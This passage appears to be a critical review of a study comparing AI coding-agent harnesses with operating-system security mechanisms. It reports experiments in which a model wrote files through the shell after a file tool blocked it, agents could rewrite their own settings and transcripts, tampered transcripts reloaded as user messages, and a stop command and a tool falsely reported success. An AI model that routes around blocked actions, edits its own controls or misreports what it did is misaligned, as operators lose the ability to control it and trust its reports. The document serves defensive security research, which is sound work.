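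Agents look better when the comparison covers only functions. Lin and colleagues match Codex's sandbox with process isolation and its approval prompts with `sudo`, the Unix command for running something with greater rights. They match Claude Code's hooks, which are checks or programs that the harness runs at set points such as before a tool call, with the security hooks in the Linux kernel. Li and colleagues also count hooks and sandboxes among their 11 isomorphic mechanisms, but only two of the others, address spaces and virtual machines, are protections. All four protections work at the boundary between the agent and its host, and the remaining seven mechanisms are plain functions.

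Li and colleagues count a mechanism as missing when the agent itself lacks it. They would still record a memory limit for each task as missing if an operator used the host's kernel to cap the whole agent's memory. Their list also counts some gaps twice. At least five of the 65 missing entries only refer to another entry, such as the Linux feature for limiting groups of processes, which appears under both isolation and resource accounting. Without those five, the share of missing mechanisms would fall only from 56% to 54%.

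The evidence behind the verdicts is uneven. Li and colleagues tested 25 of the mechanisms themselves. They cite other work on agents for ten, including three they also tested. The other 84 verdicts come from their own analysis of documentation and design.

### How the experiments worked

Li and colleagues ran 13 experiments on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI to cover the 25 tested mechanisms. They prioritized cases where the documentation did not make clear whether code or only a prompt enforced a boundary. Each run started in a fresh container without internet access, and a local relay connected the agent to a single model, gpt-6.1-sol. They tested each product's default permissions, a mode for editing files, and a "bypass" mode that skips the usual protections.

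In scripted runs, a script made the tool calls instead of the model, which shows whether the harness would block an action regardless of the model's behavior. In real-model runs, usually five per test, gpt-6.1-sol chose its own actions, which shows whether a model in practice takes an action that the harness does not block.

Like Pirch and colleagues, the researchers judged results by checking the machine rather than the agent's output. One tool printed "deleted" for a command that the harness had refused. In another early test, two agents fetched no web content, so a search for leftover content passed without testing anything. After that, they counted an action as blocked only if they could confirm that the agent had attempted it.

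Five runs are few. When all n runs give the same result, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval is

n / (n + 1.96²)

For n = 5 this is about 0.57, so a result of five out of five is compatible with a true rate of 57%. Scripted runs avoid this problem because they are deterministic.

Using one model for all three products makes it easier to attribute differences to the harness. But people normally run Claude Code with Anthropic's own models, and the real-model results do not show how it behaves with those. Li and colleagues also report no attack success rates, so their results show where a boundary is absent, but not how often planted text would lead a model to do something the boundary would have blocked.

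The results apply to the versions tested. Li and colleagues used Claude Code 2.1.289, and Anthropic already documents a change to Claude Code's hooks in version 2.1.314.

### What the harnesses enforced

The three products share several gaps but differ in others:

| Test | Claude Code | Codex CLI | Gemini CLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| File tool refuses to write outside the project, in bypass mode | No | No | Yes |
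| Shell can write outside the project, in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can rewrite its own settings, in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent can rewrite its own transcript, in bypass mode | Yes | Yes | No |
| Sub-agent has its parent's permissions | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Resuming a session loads an altered transcript | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Stopping a background task ends its process | No | Yes | No stop tool |

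Gemini CLI is the clearest example of what happens when only one tool enforces a check. Its file tool blocked writes outside the project even in bypass mode, but its shell allowed them. In all five real-model runs, the model wrote the file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had blocked the write. Nothing in the test was hostile, and the model used the shell to complete its task.

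Li and colleagues conclude that the products enforce boundaries on each tool instead of on the whole process. They also write that no path check applies once an agent uses a shell, but their measurements support this only for bypass mode. In the other two modes, Codex's kernel sandbox held. It confines the processes that a command starts, which is the kind of check they recommend.

Network access showed a similar pattern. The built-in web tools of Claude Code and Gemini CLI check which machine they are about to contact, but a shell command could reach an internal machine in all three products. With the real model, Codex reached it in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one, while Claude Code's model made no attempt. The Codex runs presumably didn't use the sandbox, since its default profile gives commands no network access.

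Sub-agents received exactly as much authority as the agent that started them. In all 45 runs, covering every product and mode, a sub-agent could write outside the project if and only if its parent could. OpenSSH, by contrast, handles network traffic in a child process with almost no rights. A coding agent could similarly restrict a sub-agent that only reads web pages, but these products did not do so automatically.

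The parent also has to identify who wrote each report it receives. Claude Code and Gemini CLI alter the report's text so that a false sender label in it cannot pass for the real one. Codex adds its label as plain text, so the parent cannot distinguish it from a false one. Li and colleagues did not test whether a false label changed the parent's behavior.

Claude Code's command for stopping a background task reported success while the process kept running, so an operator who relied on that report would think the task had stopped.

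### Saved sessions and notes

A transcript records the conversation and the agent's tool calls, and the harness reloads it when someone resumes the session. None of the three products checked whether anyone had altered the transcript. In all 24 runs, a record the researchers had added was reloaded as a message from the user.

Someone needs write access to the user's files to alter a transcript, so the missing check does not let an outsider in by itself. But it can make an earlier failure last longer and give it more authority. For example, text in a tool result might lead an agent to alter its own transcript, and the agent could later read the altered record as the user's words. Gemini CLI refused to rewrite its transcript in the test, but only because it filters a certain piece of shell syntax.

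Resuming a session did not restore old permissions, which limits the damage. A scheduled task did survive in Claude Code, but it did not run within the 200 seconds the researchers waited.

Notes in an agent's memory files last even longer, because all three products loaded their text as instructions at the next session. A note in the user's general file appeared in every project, and deleting the file left a copy in the transcript. OpenClaw's newer practice of labelling memories by origin addresses part of this problem.

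The model sometimes compensated for a missing check. For example, Claude Code's file tool rejects a change based on an outdated copy of a file, but the other two products' tools do not. The real model still kept another person's edit in all 99 valid runs, by rereading the file or adding to its end. A different model might overwrite the edit, and those two tools would not prevent it.

Of the 25 tested verdicts, 16 matched the documentary analysis, seven became more precise, and two changed from missing to degraded. Li and colleagues reason that if the 84 analytic verdicts changed at the same rate, at least half of the 116 mechanisms would still be missing. But both changes occurred among the 13 tested mechanisms that the analysis had called missing. If the 54 untested missing entries changed at that rate, about eight would change, leaving 57 of 116 mechanisms missing, or 49%. The tested mechanisms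 were also not a random sample, so the untested ones may change at a different rate. Only a far higher error rate would overturn the broader finding that agents lack many protections.

### Anderson's requirements applied to agent defences

Li and colleagues also graded existing defences by Anderson's requirements that a reference monitor be impossible to bypass, tamper-proof and verifiable. Rules in the system prompt fail all three, because the model may not follow them, untrusted text in the same input can override them, and their effect depends on a neural network whose behaviour nobody can verify. Delimiters around untrusted text fail for the same reasons. Li and colleagues say the same of models trained to put a developer's instructions above text from tools, but in their grades they give such training partial credit for being hard to bypass. The partial credit seems fair, because training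 can make a model ignore more planted instructions, though it cannot guarantee that the model ignores all of them.

Defences outside the model did better. Li and colleagues give designs such as CaMeL, Progent and FORGE, along with hooks and host sandboxes, full marks for resisting bypass and tampering. Their standard for verification is looser than Anderson's, because they ask whether someone can check the policy in advance, while he wanted the mechanism itself to be small enough to verify. A host sandbox gets full marks even though it depends on an entire kernel, and the Linux and macOS kernels are far larger than the system Anderson rejected as too big. His standard is achievable, since researchers have proved a small kernel called seL4 correct, but these products do not run on it.

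Li and colleagues add that, besides sitting outside the model, a check must cover every route to the resource and have settings the agent cannot change. Claude Code's hooks show how much these conditions matter.

Users of Anthropic's coding agent define hooks in settings files. The experiments showed that an agent in bypass mode can write to its own settings, but did not establish that the running program would adopt the change. Administrators can also define hooks in managed settings, which Anthropic ranks above every other source, and no other setting can switch those hooks off. A hook that an agent could alter on a personal laptop can therefore be tamper-proof on a company-managed one.

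Li and colleagues grade hooks as impossible to bypass, but in their list of mechanisms they mark hooks and permission rules as degraded because a different command with the same effect can get past them. Both judgments can be right, since the harness may run the hook every time while the rule inside it fails to match the action. Anthropic describes the filter that decides which shell commands trigger a hook as "best-effort" and recommends its permission system for firm prohibitions.

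A hook can also fail open. If a hook relies on an MCP server that is not connected, Claude Code reports an error and continues, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults. Where Claude Code and Codex used models to approve actions, a failed reply always blocked the action, but those models judged text that the agent had supplied.

### Five problems that may not be new

Li and colleagues list five problems and say that no operating-system defence transfers directly to any of them. But in their own comparison with conventional systems, they give an old threat and a standard defence for several of these problems.

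The agent writes its own audit log, a problem the harness could fix by keeping an append-only log, as conventional systems do. Li and colleagues also want each action linked to the input that caused it, which is harder. CaMeL's labels record where a value such as an email's recipient came from, but an agent that reads everything into one context and then chooses freely leaves no such record.

The harness could also use a conventional remedy for reloading saved sessions without a check: sign each record and reject any whose signature does not match. The signing key would need protection, because the experiments showed that a process can read the environment variables of the user's other processes, where programs often keep secrets. Signing would stop someone from passing off new text as the user's, but it would not remove a planted instruction that the agent had read, since the harness would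 have signed that record too.

The lack of a trusted clock is not new either. Operating systems provide a clock that ordinary programs cannot set, and the agents could read it through the shell. The agent never acted on a false date in a note in 30 runs, but it accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 runs of another test. A conventional program that relies on a remote time server can make the same mistake. The harness could supply the host's time and enforce deadlines itself, so that a rule such as "no deployment before Monday" would not depend on what the model had read.

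Error messages are a stronger candidate for a real difference between agents and operating systems, but they are more a case of prompt injection than a separate problem. A kernel reports an error as a numbered code, and the program's own code decides how to respond. A failed tool call returns ordinary text, which the model interprets. The harness could replace some of these messages with codes, but a coding agent needs the compiler's explanation to fix a fault. That explanation is untrusted text and carries the same risk as a web page that loads successfully.

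The last claim concerns tokens, which use computing time and cost money. Computing time has cost money before, as when Tymshare, the company in Hardy's story of the confused deputy, sold it.

Limits on tokens also exist already. LinuxJedi's blog post *When the Docs Fall Short* quotes Claude Code's documentation on an option that stops a non-interactive run at a set number of dollars. Li and colleagues write that tokens have no budget at all, but their experiments used non-interactive runs, so their verdict of "missing" looks too strong for Claude Code. Docker's *Budget* describes limits on money, tokens and working time for agents that run on Docker's software, and a run has no limit unless someone sets one.

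Sub-agents make such limits harder to design. If each of N agents has its own allowance B, the run can spend

N × B

and an agent can raise the total by starting more sub-agents. Docker avoids this by having agents that name the same budget draw on one shared amount, so their combined spending cannot exceed B. Process groups in Linux share limits on memory and processor time in much the same way. Li and colleagues found no comparable limits on memory, file sizes or the number of processes inside the three coding agents.

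### Undoing an agent's work

Li and colleagues put rollback and a trustworthy audit log at the top of their list of open problems. An agent's task often takes several steps, and if it fails halfway, nothing returns the files, notes and accounts to a consistent state. The subsystems for files, concurrency and stored state account for 19 of the 65 missing mechanisms.

Databases solve this with transactions. The database logs each step before carrying it out, so that after a crash it can complete the whole group of steps or undo it. Claude Code's checkpoints are a partial equivalent and can return code and conversation to an earlier point. According to the documentation that Li and colleagues surveyed, checkpoints do not undo changes made through the shell or most changes by sub-agents. As with Gemini CLI's path check, the protection depends on which tool the agent used.

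A log cannot undo an action whose effects have left the machine, such as sending the email in the report task. If the agent is interrupted before it records that it sent the email, it might send it again when it resumes. Holding outgoing messages until the other steps have succeeded would prevent some of these errors, but it would not work if the agent needed Dana's reply before it could continue.
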